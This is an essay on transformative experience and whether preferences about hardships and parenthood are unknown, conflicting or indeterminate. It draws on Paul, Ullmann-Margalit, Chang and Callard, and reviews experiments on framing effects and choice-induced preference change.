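# Transformative experience and the indeterminacy of preferences about facing hardship

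## What it could mean to have no preference about a hardship

Some hardships change the preferences by which people later judge them. Someone may enter military service or a strict monastery unwillingly and come out preferring the life that followed. Philosophers call such cases *transformative experiences*, a term L. A. Paul popularized in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. These cases raise problems for decision theory, the theory of how to choose given what one believes and wants. One problem is whether there is any fact, before the hardship starts, about whether the person wants to go through it.

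Suppose the family of Joan, a twenty-year-old woman, wants to send her away for a year of harsh training, with cold barracks, little sleep and constant correction from instructors. Joan refuses because she likes her comfort and has no wish to become tougher. If she would come to value endurance above comfort by going, and would then rank that year above the pleasant one she had missed, does she want to go?

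The obvious answer is no, and that correctly describes what Joan prefers now. A *preference* here is an all-things-considered ranking of one outcome above another, rather than a passing feeling. A trainee who curses the alarm at five in the morning may still prefer to be in training. Joan has thought about the year and ranks staying home above it, so she has a preference.

But Joan will not always judge her life by the preferences she has now. A *standpoint* is the set of preferences by which someone judges a life, and three matter here: the one Joan has before the year, the one she would have after enduring it, and the one she would have after being spared it. The third can differ from the first, because even if she stays home she will grow older and form a view of what she missed.

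It is unclear, then, which values should have authority over the decision. Richard Pettigrew, reviewing Ullmann-Margalit's essays in *Normal Rationality*, describes the difficulty as choosing between one's current and later values when the decision itself will change them. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog gives a trivial example, a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its owner turns eighty. Someone who loves Disney World now, and considers only that, will pay a lot for a pass they may hardly value at eighty.

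Transformative experiences change people faster than ageing does. The *Transformative Experience* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of change. In an epistemic change, the person learns what the experience is like, which she could not have learned without having it. In a personal change, her core preferences or life goals change. A first taste of Vegemite probably brings only epistemic change, while falling in love brings both. The entry also discusses war and bereavement. An *ordeal* is a hardship severe or long enough to be transformative in both ways. Whether a hardship is an ordeal also depends on the person, so a year that would transform Joan might teach little to someone who had already spent two winters on a trawler.

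Because of the epistemic part, Joan may not know what she is refusing. Even if she does, she may later disagree with her refusal because of the personal part. Marcus Arvan reports in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that Rachael Briggs argues that the shift in preferences causes the problem for decision theory, and that such shifts can happen without a transformative experience. That seems right for the question of authority, because even if Joan knew exactly what her later self would think, she would still have to decide how much to care.

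### Ignorance, conflict and indeterminacy

"There is no telling what she would want" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Having no preference about a hardship can mean that there is a fact about what the person prefers, but nobody knows it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a man who has never tasted pineapple but may be someone who would love it. This kind of ignorance shrinks with more information, such as reports from earlier trainees who resembled Joan, or a trial month. If there is a fact to find, estimates of her preference should settle on one answer, and that answer should not change when the question is reworded.

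The reports may not apply to a particular person, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sarah Moss in which half of all people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one cannot assume that her own chance is a half. Similarly, a high rate of satisfaction among volunteers would be little evidence that Joan would be satisfied, because her family would be sending her against her will.

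It can also mean that her earlier and later preferences conflict, though each is definite. Edna Ullmann-Margalit gives an example in a note to her essay *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends. He had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. He had preferred not to have the preferences of a contented, dull parent, but once he had them he seems to have approved of having them. He was not ignorant of anything important at either time. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

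To show a conflict, a researcher would have to find firm answers on both sides of the change. Those answers would have to stay the same when the question is reworded and when each side hears a full account of what the other thinks. More information about the training would not make the two sides agree.

The remaining possibility is that Joan's preference is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact, known or unknown, settles which of two outcomes she prefers. Suppose her cousin has never thought about the training. He would say yes if the brochure fell open at the mountains and no if it fell open at the timetable, and he has no other leaning. The sign of indeterminacy is that a person's answers keep depending on features of the question that nobody thinks relevant, even after the person has had time and information. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*,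 draw on experiments of roughly this sort to argue that people often construct a preference when they are asked. Unstable answers don't prove indeterminacy, because a person can have a settled preference and report it badly, so an experimenter has to rule out confusion and inattention first.

Unlike her cousin's, Joan's rankings may all be firm, but what she wants can still be indeterminate. If her rankings differ from one standpoint to the next and no standpoint has authority over the rest, then there is a fact about what she prefers now and a fact about what she would prefer later, but no further fact about what she wants for her life as a whole. The conflict produces indeterminacy only if no standpoint has authority over the rest, which several philosophers would deny.

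The simplest way to deny that preferences are indeterminate is to say that present preferences always decide. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, surveys critics of Paul who say standard decision theory works this way: the agent chooses by current preferences, and a transformative choice is merely a very uncertain one. On this rule, the fact that Joan does not want to go settles the matter, but the Disney World pass case is a problem for the rule.

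Another option is to combine the standpoints. Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that a person should maximise a weighted sum of the values she holds at different times. Suppose Joan's present preference for staying home has a strength of 10, and her later preference for having gone has a strength of 6. With equal weights, the sum is ½(−10) + ½(6) = −2, which counts against going. If the later standpoint gets twice the weight because she will occupy it for much longer, the sum is ⅓(−10) + ⅔(6), or about +0.7, which counts in favour of going even though the strengths of her preferences are the same. Both sums leave out the standpoint she would have if she stayed home, and they assume that preferences before and after going can be measured on the same scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that such comparisons are hard to make and that the method treats a person's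 future selves as if they were other people.

Observation can therefore distinguish ignorance from the other two claims and reveal a preference like the cousin's, but it cannot distinguish conflict from the indeterminacy that may follow from it. Once every ranking is known, the only remaining dispute is whether any rule for choosing among them is correct.

### What a fully informed person would prefer

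One way to look for such a rule is to ask what people would want if they knew enough, rather than what they want at any particular time. Actual preferences are often mistaken. Sobel describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would do her no good. Because of cases like this, theorists of well-being such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton tied a person's good to the preferences she would have with full information and no errors of reasoning. In Railton's version, her good depends on what this improved self would want her actual self to want. Connie Rosati calls the improved self the Ideal Advisor.

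The adviser is appealing in Joan's case because she would know both of Joan's possible lives thoroughly and rank them without siding with either the Joan who refuses or the Joan who comes home proud. If that ranking exists, Joan's conflict has an answer, and people who claim there is none just don't know what it is.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. The adviser needs more than facts about each life, because a person can know the facts and still be "dead to the import that we now find in them" (quoted in Villiger). She therefore has to live the lives, or do something equivalent. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, she goes through the training with a comfortable life already behind her, so her experience differs from what Joan's year would be like. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she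 gets the experience right, but she may judge the same life differently from inside different lives, and someone must then decide which judgment to use.

Rosati, in a 1995 article, thought that a person's character limits which lives she can appreciate. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains the point with ice cream. Eating licorice rather than peach does not change a person's tastes, so she can try both and compare. But it takes one kind of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others from the inside, and another to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness, and no one can be both kinds. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be such a chameleon that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that an actual person need care what such an adviser wanted for her, any more than someone who hates chocolate must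 order the chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

Norlin is not fully persuaded. He thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He adds that the arguments work only against *full* information, and that Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. That weaker theory is more believable, but it is less helpful in Joan's case. Joan at twenty, without having done the training, would still judge everything she can learn as someone who prizes comfort, so her informed preference would probably be her present one with the factual errors removed.

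Rosati makes a related complaint, that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so ignores their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals can be among the motives. This would matter if Joan secretly wished she were tougher, but she doesn't.

A defender of informed preference can also concede that the adviser ranks most pairs of lives but not all. Any version of Joan would prefer a quiet year at home to a year of training that left her crippled and bitter. This concession is sensible, but the unranked pairs are likely to be those in which the two lives produce different characters, and the defender has accepted indeterminacy in those cases. J. David Velleman's objection to Brandt also leads to indeterminacy. A person could be altered in many ways so that she knows everything,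 different alterations may leave her with different desires, and nothing singles out one alteration as the right one.

### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit's work anticipates Paul's question, which Paul develops mainly through the choice to become a parent. The 2006 essay grew out of *Opting*, a paper from the mid-1980s, and both open by comparing decision theory to physics. Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects but fail for the very small and the very large, and she suggests that decision theory has a similar range. The very small decisions are choices between identical things, such as candies in a bowl, where people have no reason to take one over another and simply pick. She calls the very large decisions *opting*.

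A case of opting has four features. The choice is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires, it is irrevocable or nearly so, and the person knows both of these things when choosing. The rejected option also stays on the person's mind afterwards, as something they may measure their life against. One example is Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved.

Ullmann-Margalit's argument that nobody can opt rationally starts from the usual account of rational choice, on which the rational act is the one that best satisfies the chooser's desires, given the chooser's beliefs. Those beliefs and desires make up the chooser's *rationality base*, which opting replaces. Ordinary learning also changes what people believe and want, but they can partly calculate those changes in advance. Opting is more like the sudden switch from seeing a vase in a drawing to seeing two faces.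 The chooser knows that a new base is coming but cannot know what it will contain, and has to choose from within what Ullmann-Margalit calls "the prison of his present rationality base".

She does not conclude that people who make such choices are irrational. "Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable, or merely not mad, and only the first is out of reach. Readers differ on how far she thought people could still be reasonable. Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, takes her to hold that people must make big decisions without reasons, in a leap in the dark. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), from Oxford University Press, interprets her as hoping that people can opt reasonably even though they cannot opt rationally, while leaving open how they could do so. Her earlier paper supports the second reading, because she leaves open whether people can opt reasonably and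 then describes one strategy that she calls reasonable.

The strategy is to break the decision into small, reversible steps, each of which gives a foretaste of the later self as well as the later life. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor with an offer from an unfamiliar country can go for a term, then for a year with the family. Joan could try a weekend, then a month. The method has limits, which Ullmann-Margalit partly concedes. Some choices cannot be divided this way. A run of small steps can also be what she calls *drifting*, in which someone takes one modest decision after another and sees only in retrospect that together they set the course of a life. After a month in the barracks, Joan may already be deciding whether to stay by slightly different standards from those she had when she agreed to the weekend.

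Ullmann-Margalit also excluded two kinds of case that matter a lot for ordeals: turning points that come from outside, such as a draft to serve in a war, and decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others. Her subject was the person who chooses for herself and is changed by the choice. If Joan's family sends her away, they make the choice, but Joan is the one whose rationality base will change. Taking the year in small steps then protects her only if they let her leave.

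## Becoming a parent: choosing without knowing what it is like

The main example in Paul (2015), *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, is a person with no children who has the health, money and opportunity to have one. Unlike Joan, she is free to choose. She tries to choose well by thinking about what being a parent would be like for her, comparing it with what staying childless would be like, and talking it over with her partner. Paul argues that deciding this way is not rational, whichever option she takes, although most people would call it responsible.

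### Paul's argument

Paul starts from decision theory. A rational chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Real people cannot do this exactly, and Paul accepts rough values. But the chooser still needs some value for each outcome, just as someone working out what a lottery ticket is worth needs some idea of the prize.

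Paul sets moral reasons aside and holds that the value that matters most in this decision is what the outcome will be like for the chooser. She may also want to pass on her genes, but life as a parent could be so good or so bad for her that it would outweigh that wish, so she cannot ignore it.

The next premise is that she cannot know beforehand what parenthood will be like. Paul borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned all the science of colour from black-and-white books. Mary learns what red looks like when she first sees it. Until then she does not know whether it will delight or frighten her, and even if someone told her it would frighten her, she would not know how much. Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position. Looking after a nephew does not teach her what it is like to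 carry, bear and grow attached to a child of her own, partly because it does not set off the same hormonal changes.

So she has no value to put in, and Paul does not count a lucky guess as a rational basis for a choice. Rules for choosing without probabilities, such as *maximin* (pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad), do not help either. A diner can use maximin to order the steak over the odd seafood because she has eaten bad seafood before and knows how much she would mind it. She could not use it to decide about Vegemite if she had never tasted anything like it. The argument also applies to the decision to stay childless, since the comparison needs a value for each option. Paul concludes that deep sadness at being unable to have a child is not rational if it comes from a belief about what parenthood would have been like, though she adds that this does not make the sadness wrong.

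The last premise is that the chooser's preferences will change. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul imagines a woman who can permanently become a vampire. All her friends have already done it and love it, but they now have the preferences of vampires, which she does not share. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) quotes a later passage, which adds a vegetarian neighbour whom a vampire bit against her will and who now loves the life too. Joan would be in the neighbour's position if her family sent her away and the training worked.

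In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) treats the epistemic change and the personal change as separate challenges to decision theory. Most replies to Paul concern the epistemic challenge.

### Learning the value from other people

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that becoming a parent is like seeing red for the first time. Before she had a child, she had felt something like a parent's love for a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby and had loved that baby. When her own child came, the love felt much as she had imagined. She could not have known in advance whether her pregnancy would be easy or she would get postpartum depression, but she had a fair idea of what each would be like.

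According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that parenthood may then not have been transformative for Harman, because she had already had the relevant experience. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the argument a good deal, because whether a prospective parent faces Paul's problem depends on her history. Someone who grew up looking after four younger brothers may not face it.

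Another of Harman's objections grants that people don't know what parenthood is like before they choose it. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box, all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, and they seem to have lived fuller lives since. Harman argues that she could rationally open the box with no idea what was in it. Dougherty and colleagues give a similar example, a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair that thousands of customers have entered and all have greatly valued. They conclude that a person can estimate how valuable an experience would be for her without knowing what it is like. The same applies to hardships. Most people don't know what a year of isolation in a maximum-security prison is like, but they can still tell that it would be bad.

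Paul accepts that it is rational to enter the closet, as she told Dougherty and colleagues. She replies that people who have been through a transformative experience often differ widely about its value. Parenthood is an example. The surveys she cites are mixed, but one large analysis found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than non-parents, and an average does not show a prospective parent whether she will be one of the lucky ones. (Harman doubts that such surveys measure the right thing, since parenthood may add meaning to a life while reducing everyday happiness.)

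If that is the reply, though, the difficulty is mixed evidence, which is a problem everywhere. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Even people who know what toothpaste is like would find it very hard to say how confident they should be that the next object will be toothpaste. This seems right. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, adds that Paul allows people to rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, although someone who has never been mauled might conceivably enjoy it. If people may ignore that remote possibility, they need a reason to give weight to similar possibilities about having children. Variation in parents' reports is such a reason, but it is again a fact about the evidence.

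Paul also replies that someone who decides by statistics leaves herself out of the decision. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the data show that parents do better. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues do not, because Anne has learned something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences.

I would put the disagreement down to an ambiguity in the example.

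Anne may be wrong about how she would feel, in which case she can use the data to correct her mistake. Or she may be right about herself as she is now, while the data describe people whom having children has changed. Then she has learned what she would prefer after a change she does not now want. Reports from happy graduates of Joan's training would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Putting unknown values into the sum

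Pettigrew answers the problem of ignorance by treating an unknown value as one more thing to be uncertain about, like the weather. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) takes this approach with Mike May, who partly regained his sight through an operation in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he might have given a 50% chance to finding sight thrilling, 35% to finding it confusing and depressing, 10% to finding it scary, and so on. He had been thrilled, depressed and scared before, so he could put a rough value on each outcome.

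A prospective parent, Nora, can do the same. Let staying childless count as 0. Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that she would find parenthood rewarding, which she values at +60, a 35% chance that it would wear her down, at −40, and a 15% chance that it would leave her no better or worse off. Her sum is

0.5 × 60 + 0.35 × (−40) + 0.15 × 0 = 30 − 14 = +16,

which favours having a child.

Paul would object to the value of 60. Nora knows the word "rewarding", but not how intense the reward would be. If it were worth 20, the sum would be 10 − 14 = −4, and she should stay childless. A defender of the method can include this uncertainty. If 60 and 20 are equally likely, the average is 40 and the sum is 20 − 14 = +6. Paul denies that Nora can justify this step, because without the experience she cannot reasonably limit the range of values or their probabilities. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*,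 describes the result as a hole in the model where the value would normally go.

That is probably too strong for most prospective parents. They have watched friends give up sleep, money and work for their children, and heard some of those friends say they would do it again. Moss's example of the epidural gives Nora good reason to doubt that other people's experience applies to her, but she should respond by considering a wider range of values. Chang thinks that only an entirely new human capacity, such as moving from place to place by thought alone, would leave someone with no basis for judgment.

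The sum has a more serious gap. The +60 is what a rewarding life with a child would be worth to Nora once she was living it. Suppose that Nora now dislikes the idea of becoming a person absorbed in a child, even a contented one, and values that outcome at −30. With her other numbers unchanged, the sum becomes

0.5 × (−30) + 0.35 × (−40) + 0.15 × 0 = −15 − 14 = −29.

Both sums use the same probabilities for the same events. Their answers differ because one uses the values Nora may have as a parent and the other uses her current values. She could assign a probability to each standpoint being right, but that makes sense only if there is a fact about which one is right. Pettigrew's proposal to weight past and future values avoids that assumption, but Nora then has to choose the weights.

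Chang thinks standard theory already has an answer, which is to follow present preferences after taking expected later ones into account. Learning that she would probably be delighted might make Nora keener now, leave her unmoved, or even put her off if she dislikes the prospect of being delighted by that sort of life. Unlike Chang, Dougherty and colleagues agree that standard decision theory gives no guidance on how much future preferences should count. They regard this as a real problem, but an old one unrelated to new kinds of experience.

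### How much the experience matters

Paul's argument also depends on the claim that people choose mainly by what an outcome will be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tested this claim in a series of studies and found that what an outcome would be like often played only a minor part in people's decisions. They also show why not knowing what it would be like can be harmless when it plays such a minor part.

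In their example, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a child would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, so on that criterion having a child scores 1 and staying childless scores 0. Money is neutral, so each option scores 0.5. The weighted total for these two criteria is 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 for having a child and 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 for staying childless. Even if the third criterion completely favoured childlessness, the lower total would rise only to 0.425, so she can choose rationally without knowing what having a child would be like. If the weights were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the known totals would be 0.4 and 0.1, and the third criterion could add 0.5 to the lower one and reverse the result.

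Paul can accept all of this, because her claim applies only to people who care about what the outcome is like. In the 2015 paper she allows that a couple who want an heir, or more help on the farm, can choose on that basis. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, again limits the problem to people who care about what the outcome is like. The studies suggest there are fewer of them than she supposed.

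Chang goes further and argues that it would be irrational to care only about what an experience is like. May stood to gain closeness to his wife and children and less dependence on others, which are facts about his life as well as feelings. This applies strongly to ordeals, which people often undertake for their results. Joan's family wants her to become tougher, and would probably still want that even if the year felt exactly as bad as she fears.

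The problem of changing preferences remains. The weights in Reuter and Messerli's example are the ones the woman has today. After a few years with a child, she might give money half as much weight and care about something not on her list.

### Discovery, aspiration and commitment

If Nora cannot decide by comparing what the two lives would be like, she needs another way to make the choice her own. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. Philosophers call this choosing for *revelation*. Nora may not know whether parenthood would be good for her, but she can know whether she wants to find out. She already has this preference and can find it by reflection, whereas the preferences she would have as a parent would be produced by the experience.

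Chang objects that Paul's proposal misdescribes the decision. People who have a child want a child in their lives, and few do it mainly to find out what it is like. Another difficulty is that the value of discovery does not depend on whether the discovery is pleasant. A year in the barracks and a year at sea might both show Joan who she could become, so a wish to find out would not help her choose between them. Since Joan has no such wish, Paul's proposal gives her no reason to go.

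Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people become parents or music lovers over years, not in a single moment of decision. During that time, they work at caring about something whose value they only partly grasp. In one of her examples, a student takes a music class because she wants to love music she does not yet appreciate. The student must see some of the music's value to have a reason to attend, but she would not need the class if she already saw all of it. Callard calls a reason *proleptic* when the person acting on it knows she does not yet fully understand it.

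On Callard's account, the value already exists, but the student creates her own preference for it by gradually learning to see it. This plausibly describes many people who want children before they can say much about why. But after years of effort, the student may be unable to tell whether she has learned to see a value or has merely got used to something. The account also requires at least a faint wish to change. It can apply to a recruit who wants to become braver, but not to Joan, because she does not want to be tougher.

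On Chang's own account, making a choice can itself change a person. She calls this *choice-based* transformation and separates it from *event-based* transformation, in which something that follows a choice changes the person, as May's new sight did. Choice-based transformation is possible when two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang tests for this by slightly improving one option. If having a child and staying childless were exactly equal for Nora, the offer of a part-time nanny should make having a child the better option. If the offer leaves her as torn as before, the options were not equal.

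Chang holds that when the merits of the options do not settle the choice in this way, a person can commit herself to one of them, for instance to the bond between parent and child, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. She becomes someone who has most reason to have a child. Someone who goes along because all her friends are having children has drifted rather than committed herself in this sense. But commitment cannot make just any option the one a person has most reason to choose. If having a child would make Nora suicidal, she has most reason not to have one, and no act of will can change that.

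On Chang's account Nora creates her preference, whereas on Paul's she finds a wish for discovery that she already had. Chang's account is weakest in its test for parity, because someone who simply does not know which life is better could also stay torn if offered a nanny. A small improvement would not remove a large doubt, so being torn is poor evidence that there is nothing left to know about which life is better.

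All three accounts require the person to take part herself. Joan's family cannot be curious, aspire or commit on her behalf. Chang notes that military training may not change someone in the same way if others force it on her, so Joan's family cannot assume that she would change as the volunteers did.

### Ignorance or no preference

Paul's claim that the value of parenthood is unknowable is about ignorance, and she presents it that way. At the start of the 2015 paper, she sets aside cases in which the value of an outcome is indeterminate. She later says that the obstacle is a limit on what people can know, since if an exact physical duplicate of the chooser had a child and reported what value to assign, the chooser could use that value. This example requires that there be a value to report.

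In a talk published by Edge.org, Paul seems to go further. She imagines someone in Thailand choosing a breakfast of pineapple or durian, a pungent fruit the diner has never tasted. Paul says that the utility of tasting durian is "not defined" and that the diner cannot, in a sense, have a preference. But Paul means a preference about taste. The diner may have no such preference yet, but presumably she would either like durian or not, and one bite would probably settle it. Sobel's man who has never tried pineapple is in the same position. Friedman points out that decision theory gives no verdict when someone has no determinate preferences. That is a limit on the theory, and it does not show that prospective parents lack determinate preferences.

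The change in preferences is a better candidate, because more information would not remove it. Nora could know both of her sums exactly, −29 by her present values and +16 by those she would have as a parent, and still have to decide which to use. But this is a conflict between two definite sets of preferences, and Paul asks which matters more without showing that the question has no answer.

Chang's case comes closest to one in which there is no preference to know. If the two lives are on a par for Nora and she has not committed herself to either, she may have no preference between them for anyone to discover, however well they know her.

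## Poetry readings and blind choices: experiments on unsettled preferences

We can't learn from argument alone how often people lack a preference, as Nora may, but experimenters can check whether people's answers keep depending on irrelevant features of the question. They have done this with choices much smaller than Nora's.

### The professor's poetry reading

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence, and he gets his friends to trade their belongings for a turn by treating the chore as a privilege. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people even know if an experience would be good or bad for them. At the end of a marketing class at Berkeley, 146 undergraduates learned that Ariely, their professor, would give a fifteen-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. Hypothetical questions asked 75 of them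 whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other 71 whether they would attend if he paid them $2. All the students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

Students got their question at random, so the wording made the difference for about 27% of them. If the question about paying deterred nobody who would otherwise have come, then whichever question they got, about 8% would have attended and 65% would have stayed away. Most of the class may therefore have had a settled answer, and the result is about the minority who did not.

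The students may have taken the question as a clue to the reading's quality, since people usually charge for good things and pay others to put up with bad ones. Ariely and his co-authors designed another experiment, at MIT, to remove the clue. The professor first read a minute of Whitman aloud. Each student then answered one of two questions printed on the same sheet, depending on whether the last digit of their social security number was odd or even, so they could all see that the assignment was arbitrary. The gap grew, with 49% of the 35 students who considered paying willing to attend for free, against 9% of the 46 who considered being paid.

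On average, both groups still wanted to be paid to attend the reading, $1.13 for those who had considered paying and $4.46 for the others. In a separate experiment with 164 students, who heard no sample, one group would on average pay to attend, while the other wanted compensation. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so their answers were consistent once they had a starting point. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a preference existed before anyone asked.

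They had found the same pattern with prices in 2003. Business students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay it for a bottle of wine, and then gave the most they would pay. On average, students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $8.64, and those in the highest fifth offered $27.91. Later attempts to repeat the pricing work had mixed results. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a retest by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis that found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another team reported a failure to replicate when its data actually agreed with the original. Both retests measured how large a sum people named, and neither tested whether a question can make an experience attractive or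 unattractive.

Even so, the poetry experiments do not show that the students' preferences were indeterminate, meaning that no fact settled what they preferred. The students had little time or reason to think hard about a poetry reading, and some may have had a preference but reported it carelessly.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers can check for carelessness by putting the same question to the same people several times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with a more serious subject. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life each would gain, the number of children who depended on them and their record of violent crime. Each session had 60 such pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session,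 with the details reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own more frequent answer about 35% of the time, so even on the hard pairs the average participant was not just guessing. But these averages could include both people who never changed their answer and people who answered at random.

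Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices fit both explanations. Keswani and his co-authors conclude that researchers often cannot tell a real change of mind from noise by looking at choices alone and also need people's reasons. They raise this as a problem for training AI systems on human preferences. The error rate of their models of individual participants was about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

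The participants had no medical role and were judging strangers, and the whole study took days. It shows that judgments can remain unstable even when they are repeated and the topic is serious. It does not show whether people waver as much about their own lives.

### Choosing first and preferring afterwards

Researchers have also studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. If it does, a preference someone expresses after choosing may not have existed beforehand.

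The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel discomfort because the rejected item had good points and the chosen one had bad points, and they relieve it by revising their opinions so that the choice feels right. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people infer what they like by observing their own choices, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes.

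Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings of the chosen and rejected options would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man's true ratings of two posters are 6 and 8 out of 10, but he rates imprecisely and gives both a 7. When he has to choose, he will probably take the one he likes more. When he rates them again, he is unlikely to make the same errors, so his rating of the chosen poster will probably rise towards 8 and his rating of the other will fall towards 6, even though he likes each poster as much as he did before.

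They tested this by having some people choose only after they had ranked the items twice. In the first study, 80 people ranked fifteen art prints and chose between the ones they had placed seventh and ninth. Among those who chose between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. Among those who chose at the end, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places before the choice. In the second study, 100 people knew that they would receive the print they picked, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = .06). Most of the apparent effect in the first study, and about half in the second, therefore did not come from choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the mathematical theorem behind the objection was incorrect as stated. Part of the theorem can be rescued, and the control-group results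 do not depend on it.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, answered the objection with choices that could not reveal existing preferences. Their 21 participants rated 80 holiday destinations and then believed they were choosing between pairs of names flashed too briefly to see, but only nonsense symbols appeared. After a participant pressed the left or right key, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with a star above the "chosen" one. Ratings of the starred destinations then rose by an average of about half the standard deviation of the individual changes (t = 2.4), while ratings of the others did not change. In two more groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change.

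The experiment is clever, but its result is fragile. The rise for chosen destinations was not reliably larger than the change for rejected ones, and Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, note that the result is significant only on a one-tailed test. They pooled four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection and got an effect of d = 0.26, where d is the difference in standard deviations. An earlier review of uncorrected experiments had put it at 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found d = 0.40, which is good evidence that the effect exists and is modest.

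It is less clear how long the change in preference lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had people choose between destinations whose names they could see and contacted them again two and a half to three years later. People rated destinations they had picked in difficult choices higher than they had before choosing, both immediately (d = 1.64) and at the follow-up (d = 1.34). But only 18 of the original 39 people took part in the follow-up, and nine of those were controls. Izuma and Murayama add that the controls made their choices years after the first session, which makes the comparison doubtful, and that the paper reports no significant difference between the groups at the later date. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, no difference in ratings of faces remained after two weeks.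 In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, however, people chose odours before smelling them, came to like the chosen ones more, and still did later.

The effect may also depend on the options being vague. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a preregistered test with real money. People first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was either plainly worse, so that they took the target, or plainly better, so that they turned it down. They then chose between the target and a new lottery with different advantages. Among the 586 people analyzed, those who had taken the target lotteries earlier picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had turned them down. People could see the prizes and odds, so an earlier choice had little room to influence their opinions. The earlier choices were also easy, and dissonance theory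 predicts a change mainly after hard ones.

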